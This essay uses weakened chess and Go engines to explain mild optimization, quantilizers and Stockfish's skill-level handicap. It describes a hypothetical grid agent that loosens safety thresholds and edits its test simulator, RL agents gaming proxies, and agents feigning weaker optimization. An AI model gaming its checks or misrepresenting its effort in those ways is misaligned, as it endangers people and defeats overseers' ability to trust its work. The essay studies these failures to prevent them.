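# What Humanlike Chess and Go Engines Teach About Limiting Optimization Strength

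## Optimizing too hard, and how game engines choose moves

A chess or Go engine is a program that chooses moves. The best engines far exceed every human player, so programmers have to weaken them to give a person a reasonable game. Researchers who study the risks of advanced AI have a problem that looks similar. They want systems capable of *mild optimization*, which means pursuing a goal without searching for the most extreme way of achieving it. Engines are useful to these researchers because people have weakened them in many ways and measured the results. Whether those results apply to an AI agent acting in the world depends on what each method limits.

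### Why optimizing harder can give worse results

An AI system optimizes a measurable score, such as a count of failures or the output of a model trained on people's ratings. This score, called a *proxy objective*, may differ from what the system's makers want. It usually matches their wishes for ordinary actions but can diverge badly for strange ones, and a strong optimizer is good at finding strange actions with high scores.

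In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) imagine a coding agent that maintains a power grid's software. Its score depends on the number of outages and on whether its code passes simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold. So the agent loosens the thresholds and then edits the simulator so that the tests still pass. This reduces outages but raises the risk of a catastrophic blackout. The danger comes from the agent's competence. An agent taking random actions on the same grid would probably do little damage, because it would struggle to get even one code change accepted.

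An example with invented numbers shows the pattern. Suppose an agent has 100 possible plans, each with a different proxy score from 1 to 100. Each plan's true value equals its score, except that the plan scoring 100 has a true value of −200. The agent examines some number of plans, drawn at random, and carries out the one with the highest score.

| Plans examined | Average proxy score | Average true value |
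|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.5 | 47.5 |
| 5 | 84.2 | 69.2 |
| 20 | 96.2 | 36.2 |
| 50 | 99.0 | −51.0 |
| 100 | 100 | −200 |

Some search helps a good deal, since searching five plans gives a better result than considering only one. Beyond that point, the score keeps rising while the true value falls sharply. Across the 100 plans, the score and the true value have a correlation of about 0.63, which many people would take as a sign that the score is a decent measure. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes the general point that a positive correlation in some reference set of cases does not establish that maximizing the proxy will maximize the target.

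*The Veto Variable* (2026) describes a 2023 experiment in which Gao, Schulman and Hilton found the same pattern. As they optimized a system harder against a learned model of human preferences, the proxy score kept rising, but performance by the "true" standard peaked and then fell. That standard was itself a fixed model used in place of human judges, so the experiment didn't directly measure real people's preferences.

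*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* adds that stronger optimization does not always reduce performance on the target, and that the effect depends on the measure, the available choices and the environment. In the toy example, deleting one plan out of 100 would make full optimization harmless, but it is hard to know which plan to delete. Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that nobody can tell in advance at what point further optimization will start to reduce performance on the target. They add that training introduces errors even when the objective is perfect, because data are finite, models have limited capacity and training stops short of the optimum. They conclude that general-purpose systems need a principled limit on optimization. That conclusion relies on their view that severe failure is the default under strong optimization, which is more contestable than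 the claim that proxies are imperfect.

Mild optimization is meant to supply such a limit. The alignment wiki entry *soft optimizer* gives the example of an agent asked to paint one car pink. A mild optimizer paints one car and stops, but a modest goal does not guarantee this. Suppose the agent gets 1 point if at least one car is pink and 0 otherwise. In an uncertain world, a maximizer always has a reason to spend more resources making sure it succeeds, because it ranks a plan with a 0.9999 chance of success above one with a 0.999 chance. Changing the rule to "accept any plan with at least a 0.95 chance" allows the agent to stop, but it also allows the agent to choose a plan with a 0.99999999 chance or to build a second agent that maximizes.

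The entry also distinguishes mildness from low impact. An agent that tries to minimize its side effects could do so to a bizarre extreme and break its makers' measure of those effects. Mildness is meant to reduce the optimization pressure on all such measures, so that a small flaw in one matters less. One proposal is the quantilizer, which picks at random from the best fraction of actions. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, acknowledges that aiming for good but not maximal strategies gives up some of the benefits of smarter-than-human AI along with some of the risks.

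### How an engine picks a move

In 1950, Claude Shannon split computer chess into two parts, a search through possible continuations and an evaluation of the positions at the end of them (Ciancarini and Pareschi, 2026, *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?*). Engines still have both parts. The evaluation is a *value function*, which estimates the expected result from a position. Many engines add a *policy*, which gives each available move a probability to guide where the search looks first.

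Stockfish, the leading open-source chess engine, descends from the older of two designs. That design starts from minimax, a method that looks ahead a fixed number of half-moves, evaluates the final positions and carries the values back to the start, assuming that each side picks the move that is best for itself. The number of positions to search grows very fast with depth. According to an estimate in the Stockfish project's FAQ, plain minimax would reach only 8 or perhaps 10 half-moves, even at millions of positions per second.

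Alpha-beta search removes much of this work without changing the answer. Suppose the engine has found that White's first candidate move leaves White half a pawn ahead after Black's best reply. It turns to a second candidate and immediately finds a reply that leaves White a pawn behind. The engine can drop this move without checking Black's other replies, because Black already has a way to make it worse for White than the first. According to *DeepChess* (2017), with $B$ moves per position and a depth of $D$, alpha-beta search can cut the number of positions from $B^D$ to $B^{D/2}$. Engines approach the lower number when they try good moves first. For 30 moves per position and a depth of 8 half-moves, the number falls from about 656 billion to 810,000.

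Stockfish then makes riskier cuts by discarding or shortening lines that look poor. It also extends lines that look important, such as checks. At a depth of 50, version 15.1 followed only about 1.5 moves per half-move, out of the 20 to 40 usually available. As a result, it sometimes misses a short checkmate that plain minimax would have found.

Stockfish's evaluation has changed more than its search. In 2017 it scored positions with a weighted sum of human-designed features, such as material, pawn structure and king safety. Stockfish 16.1 removed the last of that handcrafted evaluation in 2024 and used only neural networks to score positions. For Stockfish 19, released in 2026, developers trained the network on hundreds of billions of positions they had rescored with a strong network from the rival engine Leela.

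Leela Chess Zero (Lc0) belongs to the newer family, along with DeepMind's AlphaZero and the Go engine KataGo. These programs use Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), which repeatedly explores promising lines, guided by a policy and a value function. Rautureau's *Human-Like Game-Playing Agents* contrasts alpha-beta, a depth-first search that works through one branch at a time, with MCTS, a best-first search that keeps statistics on the whole tree and grows it unevenly towards the moves that look best.

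Lc0's *Alphazero Primer* lays out the loop. Starting from the current position, the program follows moves down the tree until it reaches a position it has not yet evaluated. The neural network evaluates that position and assigns probabilities to the moves available there. The program then passes the value back up the path, updating the averages, and begins again. At each step down it follows the move with the highest value of

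$$Q + c\,P\,\frac{\sqrt{N_{\text{total}}}}{1+N}$$

where $Q$ is the average value found below that move, $P$ is the policy's probability for it, $N$ is the number of visits it has had, $N_{\text{total}}$ is the number of visits to the position above it, and $c$ sets how much the program explores. Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, the paper that introduced KataGo, used $c = 1.1$.

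Suppose a position has had 100 visits. Move A has an average of $Q = 0.2$, a probability of $P = 0.5$ and 60 visits, so its total is 0.2 + 0.09 = 0.29. Move B has a lower average of 0.1 and a probability of 0.3, but only 10 visits, so its total is 0.1 + 0.3 = 0.4. The program visits B next because its total is higher. When the budget runs out, the program plays the move with the most visits, which is normally one that kept looking good when checked repeatedly.

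AlphaZero learned its policy and value function from games against itself, starting from random play. In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) trained the value function to predict the result of each game and the policy to predict what the search would choose. AlphaZero examined 80 thousand chess positions per second against Stockfish's 70 million, and it lost none of the 100 games in their match. People search far less than either engine. Rautureau cites Adriaan de Groot's classic study, in which strong players considered 3 or 4 moves and calculated 5 or 6 moves ahead.

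### Measuring strength, mistakes and resemblance

An *Elo rating* is a number for playing strength, and only differences between ratings mean anything. If players A and B have ratings $R_A$ and $R_B$, the expected score of A is

$$E_A = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

with a win counting 1 and a draw one half. A player rated 1900 who meets one rated 1500 has an expected score of 1/(1 + 0.1), or about 0.91, so roughly 91 points from 100 games.

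The formula can also convert a match score into a rating gap. The Stockfish FAQ describes a match with 19 wins, 2 losses and 79 draws as a convincing win, but the score of 0.585 corresponds to a gap of only about 60 points. Ratings from different pools of opponents are also hard to compare. Some lists have put Stockfish above 4000, but placing it on the human scale would require people to score at least a handful of draws and wins against it.

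Engines report their evaluations in *centipawns*, or hundredths of a pawn. The unit once tracked material fairly closely. Stockfish now ties it to results, so that an advantage of 100 centipawns means a 50% chance of winning against an equally strong engine, with nearly all the remaining games drawn. The playing site Lichess converts centipawns differently, with a formula that the forum thread *Which centipawn calculation algorithm is Lichess currently using?* quotes:

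$$\text{Win\%} = 50 + 50\left(\frac{2}{1 + e^{-0.00368208\,c}} - 1\right)$$

Here $c$ is the evaluation in centipawns, and +100 comes out at 59%.

Converting centipawns to a winning chance helps define a *blunder*, a move that sharply lowers the mover's chance of winning. A move that takes the evaluation from +100 to −300 loses 400 centipawns and lowers Lichess's estimated winning chance from 59% to 25%. A move from +900 to +500 also loses 400 centipawns, but lowers the estimate only from 96% to 86%. The two moves are equally bad when measured in centipawns, although only the first turns a slightly better game into a probable loss. Websites label blunders using Stockfish's evaluations; Stockfish itself does not label them.

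Researchers commonly use a separate measure, *move-matching accuracy*, for how closely a model plays like a person. They take positions from real human games and count how often the model's first choice is the move the person played. The usual way to score well is *imitation learning*, which trains a model to predict the moves people played instead of the moves that work best.

### What a programmer can restrict

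People want weaker engines for several reasons. Maia Chess' *Introducing Maia* (2020), which announced an engine that imitates players of a chosen rating, mentions sparring partners first, since losing every game badly isn't enjoyable. Another reason is teaching, because Stockfish recommends the moves it would play itself, and an average player may not know how to follow them up. Models of human play can also show which mistakes are typical at a given level, which helps researchers study how people make decisions.

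The most obvious way to limit an engine's optimization is to restrict the *amount of search*, by capping the depth or the number of positions. This is a capability limit, meaning that it restricts what a system can do rather than what it chooses to do. How much it weakens an engine depends on how much the network has already learned. According to *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), KataGo's policy network is competitive with top professionals without search. The network was trained on the results of a great many searches, so turning search off during play removes only part of the optimization.

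A programmer can instead restrict the *choice among evaluated moves*. The engine searches and ranks the moves as usual, so it still finds the best one, but it sometimes plays a lower-ranked move. A programmer can also change the *goal*, in which case the engine may search just as hard for something else. Even ordinary goals differ slightly. AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's predecessor, maximized the probability of winning, while AlphaZero maximizes the expected result, which gives draws a separate value.

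The remaining option is the *learned policy*. A programmer can train it on human games and either play its moves directly or let the engine search with a penalty for straying from the policy. In the second case, the policy is an *anchor policy*. It serves the same purpose as what AI safety researchers call a *base distribution*. This is a set of reference probabilities over actions, often taken from human behaviour, and a limited optimizer can depart from it only so far.

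A penalty needs a measure of departure, and the usual one is the *KL divergence*. For a policy $P$ and a reference $Q$ it is

$$D(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_a P(a) \log_2 \frac{P(a)}{Q(a)}$$

in bits, where $a$ runs over the available actions. Suppose a model of human play gives three moves probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. A program that copies those probabilities has a divergence of 0. One that always plays the first move has a divergence of 0.74 bits, and one that always plays the third, 3.3 bits. Always playing a move that people choose once in a thousand games would cost about 10 bits.

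Marklund and colleagues use this measure to show that a middle level of optimization can beat both extremes. Their agent picks the distribution $P$ over policies that maximizes

$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_P[\text{proxy score}] - D(P \,\|\, P_0)$$

where $P_0$ is spread evenly over the policies that do best for an agent with no information about the world or the true goal. A small $\lambda$ keeps the agent close to $P_0$, and a large one turns it into a maximizer. They prove that however little information a proxy may carry about the true goal, some proxy within that allowance and some positive $\lambda$ give a better result than $P_0$ alone, provided the policies in $P_0$ are not all equally good. They call this Goldilocks' Law. It is an existence result, and a designer who has a particular proxy in hand learns nothing from it about where to set $\lambda$. They also describe the penalty as constraining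 capabilities, though the agent in the formula knows its environment completely. What the penalty constrains is closer to choice.

### Weak, humanlike and safe

Making a system play badly, making it play like a person, and making it safe are different aims. Ciancarini and Pareschi, in their survey of chess research, record playing strength and human-likeness as separate measures, and there is good evidence that they can diverge. When the Maia team limited Stockfish to various search depths and tested it on human games, the weakened versions matched people's moves only about 35–40% of the time. Even the version that looked one half-move ahead matched players rated 1900 better than players rated 1100, whereas an engine that played like weak people should do the opposite. A humanlike system can also be strong, since a perfect imitation of the world champion would beat almost everyone.

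Neither Elo nor move-matching accuracy measures safety, which depends on the consequences of an agent's actions. The random agent on the power grid is safe because it can't do much. An agent that imitated the grid's human operators would probably not rewrite the simulator, because operators hardly ever do, but it would make their ordinary mistakes about as often as they do. Stockfish is harmless even at full strength because it can only propose chess moves, so lowering its rating by 2000 points doesn't make anyone safer.

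## Quantilizers: picking at random from the best fraction of actions

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at MIRI, proposed the quantilizer in 2015 as a substitute for the maximizer. A quantilizer ranks the actions in a base distribution, usually a human one, by their proxy scores. A 0.1-quantilizer draws an action at random from the best 10%. MIRI describes the result as a compromise between a human and a maximizer, because the proxy steers the agent towards effective actions while the base distribution keeps it among familiar ones.

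### How the choice works

Let $\gamma(a)$ be the base probability of action $a$ and $U(a)$ its proxy score. Start with the highest-scoring action and work down the ranking, adding up base probabilities until they reach $q$. The quantilizer then chooses each action above the cut-off with probability

$$Q(a) = \frac{\gamma(a)}{q}$$

and never chooses an action below it. An action that straddles the cut-off gets whatever probability is left over. Setting $q = 1$ gives back the base distribution, which is pure imitation. As $q$ shrinks towards zero, the agent approaches a maximizer, though one confined to actions with some base probability.

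The "best 10%" is a share of probability, not a count of actions, so an action that people take 60% of the time fills 60% of the ranking.

A program can do this without listing every action. It can draw 1,000 actions from the base distribution, score them, and pick at random among the best 100. A commenter on the forum post *Explained simply* notes that taking the single best of $N$ draws is simpler and almost as good. Either way, the agent needs about $1/q$ draws to find one action in the top fraction $q$, so a $q$ of one in a billion is impractical without a better search method.

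### The bound on expected cost

Suppose the proxy misses some kind of harm, and let $c(a) \geq 0$ be the amount of it that action $a$ causes. No action is more than $1/q$ times as likely under the quantilizer as under the base distribution, so

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[c] = \sum_a Q(a)\,c(a) \;\leq\; \sum_a \frac{\gamma(a)}{q}\,c(a) = \frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}_\gamma[c].$$

The middle step replaces $Q(a)$ with something at least as large, which cannot lower the sum as long as $c(a)$ is never negative. The proof assumes nothing else about $c$, so a designer who doesn't know what the harm is still knows that a 0.1-quantilizer causes, on average, at most ten times as much of it as sampling from the base distribution does.

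As an example with invented numbers, suppose an agent makes one adjustment to a warehouse's heating, and its proxy score is the money saved on the bill. Half of human operators' adjustments save \$10, 40% save \$20 and 9.99% save \$30. The remaining 0.01% switch off the frost protection, which saves \$100 but bursts the pipes and causes \$10,000 of damage that the heating bill does not show.

| Agent | Chance of burst pipes | Average saving | Average true value |
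|---|---|---|---|
| Pure imitation | 0.01% | \$16.01 | \$15.01 |
| 0.1-quantilizer | 0.1% | \$30.07 | \$20.07 |
| 0.01-quantilizer | 1% | \$30.70 | −\$69.30 |
| Maximizer | 100% | \$100 | −\$9,900 |

The 0.1-quantilizer does better than the operators even though it is ten times as likely to burst the pipes. Its average damage is the most the bound allows, \$10 compared with the operators' \$1, because the disaster ranks at the very top. Lowering $q$ from 0.1 to 0.01 adds 63 cents to the average saving and \$90 to the average damage.

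The bound is strict because it applies to each action separately. The 0.1-quantilizer's KL divergence from the operators is $\log_2 10$, or 3.3 bits, but an agent whose only limit was a KL divergence of 3.3 bits could burst the pipes about 32% of the time.

The bound also applies to the loophole of building a second agent that maximizes. A quantilizer can do this, but the probability is at most $1/q$ times what it is under the base distribution. If operators would build a maximizer once in a million decisions, a 0.1-quantilizer would do so at most once in 100,000. This analysis concerns a single decision, and MIRI acknowledges that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games.

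### Why no other rule has a better guarantee

Taylor also proved that a quantilizer gets the highest expected proxy score of any rule with the same guarantee. Suppose some other rule gives an action $a^*$ a probability above $\gamma(a^*)/q$. If $a^*$ is the only harmful action, the rule's expected harm is more than $1/q$ times that of the base distribution, which breaks the guarantee. Any rule that keeps the guarantee for every possible harm must therefore give each action $a$ a probability of at most $\gamma(a)/q$. The quantilizer gets the highest expected score under these caps because it gives the best action as much probability as its cap allows, then the next best, and so on until the probabilities sum to 1.

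The same commenter on *Explained simply* considers this theorem the important part of the work, more so than the general idea of staying close to a safe policy. The theorem mainly assumes that the designer knows nothing about the true cost except that the base policy's expected cost is bounded. Quantilizing is therefore meant for harms that nobody has thought to list. Someone who knew about the frost protection would instead forbid that one action and maximize over the rest, for a safe \$30 every time.

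Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, worked out how much depends on the harm being one-sided. He splits true performance into the proxy score and a hidden reward, and assumes that the demonstrators' average hidden reward is no worse than $-k$. If the hidden reward is never positive, the quantilizer's expected performance is at least

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[U] - \frac{k}{q}$$

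and for the best choice of $q$ no strategy has a better guarantee. In the warehouse $k$ is \$1, which gives the \$20.07 in the table.

The result changes if hidden rewards have a lower limit but no upper limit. Then either full optimization or pure imitation has the best guarantee, and anything in between is worse. If hidden rewards have no limit in either direction, only pure imitation has any guarantee, because hidden benefits can cancel hidden harms in the demonstrators' average. Suppose half of the demonstrators' actions each have an unmeasured benefit of \$1,000 and the other half each have an unmeasured harm of \$1,000. The average is zero, but if the top-scoring 10% all come from the harmful half, the quantilizer loses \$1,000 on every decision. This could easily happen to an agent whose ordinary actions have large, unpredictable effects far into the future.

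Carey also shows that a common alternative, maximizing a weighted sum of reward and resemblance to the demonstrations, lacks the guarantee even in the favourable case. Such an agent usually chooses a single action. In a continuum of actions, any single action has a base probability of zero, so its possible harm has no limit.

### Tests with flawed rewards

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues ran an early test of quantilizing in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017). Their agents moved around a grid with one, two or four goal tiles worth 0.9 each. One corrupt tile displayed a reward of 1 but was worth 0. After a million steps, an agent using Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning method, was spending almost all its time on the corrupt tile. A quantilizing agent collected a similar displayed reward and a much higher true reward, with much more variance. The best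 cut-off depended on the number of goal tiles, which a designer would not normally know.

Carey's experiments added human demonstrations. He altered three standard environments to give the agent a proxy instead of the true reward, and treated a whole attempt at the task as a single action.

| Environment | Proxy given to the agent | True performance | Demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car-RR (a car between two hills) | Distance to the right at each step | Reaching the finish quickly | 901 |
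| Hopper-RR (a simulated hopping robot) | Average forward lean at the ankle | Distance covered and time upright | 3,835 |
| Video Pinball-RR (an Atari game) | Game score | Game score, minus a penalty for trapping the ball between two bumpers | 380 |

Carey played the Mountain Car games himself, produced the Hopper attempts with a student volunteer in about four hours, and took the pinball games from an existing dataset. To build a quantilizer, he ranked the demonstrations by the proxy and trained a network to imitate only the top fraction. The methods section gives values of $q$ between 0.125 and 0.5, but the results also cover 0.1 and 0.01.

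The reinforcement learning agents gamed all three proxies. The car stayed on the right-hand hill without finishing, the hopper leaned forward and fell over, and the pinball agent trapped the ball where it would bounce indefinitely. The quantilizers had better true performance than these agents in every environment. Only the 0.01-quantilizer in Hopper-RR clearly beat a network that imitated all the demonstrations. In the other two environments, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than that network.

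The theory would suggest a different result, since its guarantee applies only in Video Pinball-RR, the one environment of the three where the hidden reward can't be positive. A simpler explanation for the success in Hopper-RR is that human attempts that leaned forward also tended to hop well, so selecting for lean also selected better demonstrations. Small samples may partly explain the disappointing results elsewhere, since the top 1% is only 9 attempts in Mountain Car-RR and 4 in Video Pinball-RR, compared with 38 in Hopper-RR. Carey points out that the guarantee holds for an exact quantilizer, whereas a trained network only approximates one from a limited sample.

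Later work has produced more plans than results. Carey mentions that Mishra, Abbeel and Mordatch independently arrived at quantilization in 2017 as a way to plan with a learned model of the environment, without much analysis of why it helped. *Scalable Soft Optimization*, Benjamin Kolb's project proposal for the 2025 round of the research programme AI Safety Camp, describes how to build quantilization into deep reinforcement learning. The agent would sample only from a reference policy's attempts whose total reward reaches a threshold $\beta$. A hard threshold causes problems for practical learning algorithms, so Kolb replaces it with a smooth curve that sharpens during training. In effect, the agent trains with an existing algorithm, but reward beyond about $\beta$ stops counting.

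This approach runs into trouble in random environments, where some high-reward attempts were just lucky, and an agent that copies them will take risks as if it controlled the luck. Kolb describes a partial fix and proposes comparing the method with the KL-penalized training that developers already use for language models.

In December 2024, LessWrong's *Quantilization* page called the quantilizer more of a theoretical tool than a practical design. In 2026, a researcher replying to comments on the newsletter of Forethought, a research organisation, said training one was still an open problem. Carey's procedure trains something like a quantilizer, but it only works where people can supply many complete attempts at the task, and only a tiny fraction of those may be useful.

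### A perfect optimizer with a few bits of choice

One objection is that a quantilizer is no different from a perfect optimizer with a very small output. On this view, a quantilizer with $q = 1/1024$ is about as capable as an optimizer that can send only 10 bits, since $\log_2 1024 = 10$. Safety researchers had already considered restricting an AI's output and mostly found it unsatisfactory, so quantilizing would have the same problems.

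The argument assumes that the base distribution consists of random strategies, and that a strategy that takes $n$ bits to describe has a probability of about $2^{-n}$. The best strategy an optimizer can describe in $n$ bits then makes up about $2^{-n}$ of the base distribution, so every strategy in the top $2^{-n}$ scores at least as well, and the quantilizer matches the optimizer. For the converse, the optimizer can search a long pseudo-random list of strategies, in which about one in every $2^n$ belongs to the top $2^{-n}$. It can describe the first of these by its position in the list, which takes about $n$ bits. The two agents can therefore reach the same scores, up to a fixed number of extra bits.

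This seems right as a claim about proxy scores, and the converse also works for a human base distribution. But equal scores don't imply equal harm, because harm depends on what the bits select. Ten bits that choose among 1,024 heating adjustments made by competent operators are much less dangerous than ten bits that a computer runs as code. If the options are $N$ fresh draws from human behaviour, an optimizer can pick a given disaster only if it is among them, and the chance of that is at most $N$ times the disaster's base probability. The limited optimizer therefore has the same kind of bound on harm as the quantilizer. The equivalence is better read as showing that a small output can be safe when people supply the options.

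The objection does hold for quantilizing over arbitrary programs or motor commands. Nearly all random motor commands would leave a humanoid robot twitching on the floor, so getting it to fetch a cup of coffee requires an extremely small $q$. Suppose the coffee plan takes 300 bits to describe, while a program that takes over other computers takes 200. A quantilizer with $q = 2^{-300}$ could find the coffee plan, but the cap on the probability of the dangerous program would be $2^{100}$, which has no effect because probabilities can't exceed 1.

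A milder version of this problem remains with human data. If operators come up with a plan of a given quality once in a million attempts, the agent needs a $q$ of about one in a million to produce such plans reliably. Its permitted harm grows by the same factor, so a disaster that operators cause once in 10,000 decisions is effectively unrestricted. Quantilizers are therefore best suited to tasks where being somewhat better than people is enough.

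### Obtaining a base distribution

The safety of a quantilizer depends on a base distribution whose average harm is small, and nobody can write one down for a complicated task. The obvious substitute is a model trained on human behaviour, but errors in such a model matter more for a quantilizer than for an imitator. Suppose the model mistakenly gives a probability of 0.1% to a strange action that no person would take, and the action scores highly on the proxy. An imitator takes it once in a thousand decisions, but a 0.01-quantilizer takes it once in ten. The bound on expected harm still holds relative to the model, but it offers little assurance if the model is wrong about people.

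A model can also be too accurate. If it could predict exactly what an operator was about to do, it would put nearly all the probability on one action, the top 10% would consist of that same action, and the quantilizer would just imitate the operator. The distribution has to include enough variety to leave room for improvement, for instance by covering many operators.

Language models seem like a convenient source of actions to sample from, since a developer can ask one to continue a text as a capable, well-meaning expert would. A single sample is roughly what such an expert would write. But selecting the most impressive of a great many samples favours characters who are rare in the training text, and one of these might be a deceptive AI posing as an expert.

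Even with perfect data, an unsafe action can remain in the top fraction, because a quantilizer does not inspect the action it draws. Taylor's assumptions allow the harm to be anywhere in the ranking, so also discarding the highest-scoring actions lowers the expected score without improving the guarantee. Discarding them on the theory that suspiciously high scores are probably errors would work in the warehouse, where dropping the top 0.01% removes only the disaster.

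### Setting q by the reliability of the proxy

To choose $q$ using Taylor's bound, the designer would have to know how much harm the base distribution does and how much more is acceptable. Jeremy Gillen argues in *Soft optimization makes the value target bigger* (2023) that the choice should be based on evidence about how reliable the proxy is.

A simple version of this uses a bound close to Taylor's. Suppose the proxy is wrong by at most $k$ on average, in either direction, over ordinary human actions. Among the top fraction $q$, its average error can be at most $k/q$. The expected true value is therefore at least $\mathbb{E}_Q[U] - k/q$, and the designer can choose the $q$ that makes this as large as possible. Counting errors in both directions means that hidden benefits can no longer conceal hidden harms. For the warehouse, without any information about which action is the bad one, the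 best settings are:

| Average error of the proxy | Best $q$ | Guaranteed average value |
|---|---|---|
| \$0.001 | 0.0001 | \$90.00 |
| \$1 | 0.1 | \$20.07 |
| \$3 | 0.5 | \$16.01 |
| \$10 | 1 (pure imitation) | \$6.01 |

A nearly perfect proxy justifies picking the top action, and a poor one justifies no optimization at all.

Gillen generalizes this by representing the agent's goal as a probability distribution over possible utility functions. He measures the reliability of that distribution with a *generalization bound*, an upper limit on a model's average error on new cases from the same source as its training data. A developer could get one by testing the model on human-rated examples held back from training. The agent then chooses the distribution over policies with the highest worst-case expected value across all utility functions consistent with the bound. The chosen distribution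 is often a quantilizer. Sometimes it also excludes the actions that look best, because their estimates are too noisy.

Developers could describe a goal imperfectly, because the agent would hold back wherever it knew little about the goal. They might ask it to run one experiment without first specifying everything people value. So far, this has only theoretical support. Gillen's toy examples use an artificial distribution and an invented error bound more than ten times the actual average error.

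He also lists several weaknesses. People can only rate outcomes they can evaluate, and the bound is uninformative about situations that could never have appeared in the training data. A quantilizer that modifies itself or builds a successor may still produce a maximizer. A trained agent might pretend to optimize less than it does. And because strong optimization requires very high certainty about values, developers would be tempted to relax the limit. A commenter adds that each small relaxation would seem to do little harm until one went too far.

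Another commenter makes a more basic objection: almost any method of restraining an agent is optimal for some worst-case problem, so a proof of optimality is only as persuasive as the problem it solves. This applies to Taylor's theorem too. Gillen accepts the point but replies that avoiding selection for errors in the proxy is the problem designers actually face, and that they can measure the bound instead of guessing a number. The remaining dispute is whether designers can learn enough from errors measured on ordinary cases about the cases an optimizer would seek out.

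A team that included Gillen asked why an agent should need a separate limit at all. According to the *AISC team report* (2023), an agent with correct beliefs about the true utility function should maximize expected utility, because it would already discount suspiciously high proxy scores. In some of the team's toy cases, actions with moderate scores had a higher expected true value than actions with extreme scores, which were more likely to be noise. But designers can't reliably supply the right starting beliefs, and exact Bayesian reasoning takes too much computation. An agent that maximizes using approximate beliefs is still optimizing a proxy, though a more sophisticated one. The team thought such beliefs would reduce the problem somewhat, and it was still working on experiments to compare that approach with soft optimization.

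## Stockfish's skill levels: a strong engine with errors added

Stockfish has a built-in handicap called Skill Level, which the user sets from 0 to 20. At 20 the engine plays its best move, and at any lower level it sometimes plays a worse one. The handicap picks at random among good moves that the engine itself supplies, whereas a quantilizer picks at random among the better actions that people might take.

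### How the engine chooses a weaker move

Stockfish searches in rounds, first to depth 1, then to depth 2, and so on until its time runs out. At full strength it looks only for the best move. Below level 20, it finds and scores at least the four best moves as candidates, or every legal move if there are fewer than four.

In Stockfish's code, the skill level sets the search depth at which the engine chooses its move. The engine chooses as soon as it finishes searching at depth 1 + level, so at level 0 it chooses after depth 1, and at level 10 after depth 11. It then keeps searching until its time is up, but plays the move it already chose. If the search ends before reaching that depth, the engine chooses from the scores it has. Some descriptions of this step omit the role of depth. *UCI & Commands* (2025), Stockfish's official list of options, mentions only a probability of playing a weaker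 move, and Adsche Tönnsen calls the method "pure probability" in the forum thread *How does stockfish level 2 work in lichess?*.

The later rounds may still have some effect. Stockfish stores search results in a table that it normally clears only before a new game, so a depth-1 search on the next turn can use results from a much deeper earlier search. Level 0's moves may therefore reflect a deeper search than its nominal depth suggests.

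The choice itself depends on a formula that a comment in the code calls "our magic formula". Let $g_i$ be the gap between the best candidate's score and candidate $i$'s score, and let $L$ be the level. The engine calculates a weakness $w = 120 - 2L$ and adds to each candidate's score a push of

$$\frac{w\,g_i + D\,r_i}{128}$$

where $r_i$ is a random whole number from 0 to $w-1$, drawn separately for each candidate. $D$ is the gap between the best and the last candidate, but never more than one pawn. The engine plays the candidate with the highest total.

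The first part of the push favours bad moves, because it gives back a fixed share of the gap. At level 0 that share is 120/128, or about 94%. At level 10 it is 78%, and at level 19 it is 64%. Apart from rounding, the engine plays the candidate with the highest value of

$$D\,r_i - (8 + 2L)\,g_i.$$

At a higher level, Stockfish therefore chooses its move after a deeper search, gives more weight to gaps in score, and draws its random numbers from a slightly smaller range.

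Users can also ask for a rating instead of a level, through an option called UCI_Elo that accepts values from 1320 to 3190. The 2026 version of Stockfish's code first converts the rating to a fraction $e = (\text{rating} - 1320)/1870$ and then calculates

$$L = 37.2473\,e^3 - 40.8525\,e^2 + 22.2943\,e - 0.311438,$$

with a minimum of 0 and a maximum of 19. The developers fitted this curve to the results of games between Stockfish at various levels and versions of another engine, Stash. A rating of 1500 becomes level 1.5, 2000 becomes 4.2, 2500 becomes 6.8 and 3000 becomes 13.8.

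Fractional levels exist because whole levels are far apart. Joost VandeVondele measured a gap of about 144 Elo points between levels 10 and 11, according to the commit message in Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20190701-1207* (2019). He rounded fractional levels up or down at random, so that level 10.5 played some moves at level 10 and others at level 11. The current code uses the exact level to calculate the weakness and drops the fraction only when setting the depth. At level 4.2, the weakness is 111.6 and the engine chooses its move after depth 5.

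### Giving away a queen at level 0

Suppose Stockfish is at level 0 and one candidate is sound while another loses the queen for nothing. Suppose also that the last candidate is at least a pawn behind the best, so $D$ is one pawn. Each candidate's total, in pawns, is then $r_i - 8g_i$. The sound move has no penalty. A queen is traditionally worth nine pawns, so the move that loses it has a penalty of 72.

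If these are the only two candidate moves, the engine gives up the queen when the losing move's random number is at least 72 higher than the sound move's. Both numbers run from 0 to 119, which makes 14,400 equally likely pairs. Of these, 1,176 meet the condition, a chance of 8.2%.

That figure depends on what a queen is worth. Stockfish's code lists a pawn at 208 units and a queen at 2,538, or 12.2 pawns, which would lower the chance to 1.8%. The engine now scores positions with a neural network, so the gap varies by position. The table gives the chance, for several gaps, that the engine picks the worse of two moves, again with $D$ at one pawn.

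| Level | Depth at which it chooses | 1 pawn worse | 3 pawns worse | 5 pawns worse | 9 pawns worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 43.9% | 32.3% | 22.5% | 8.2% |
| 5 | 6 | 35.4% | 13.2% | 1.7% | 0 |
| 10 | 11 | 26.3% | 1.4% | 0 | 0 |
| 19 | 20 | 9.9% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The zeros are exact because a large enough gap in score outweighs any possible random number. Each level therefore has a maximum error, measured by the engine's own scores when it chooses a move. The maximum is about 15 pawns at level 0, 6 at level 5, 3.5 at level 10 and a little under 2 at level 19.

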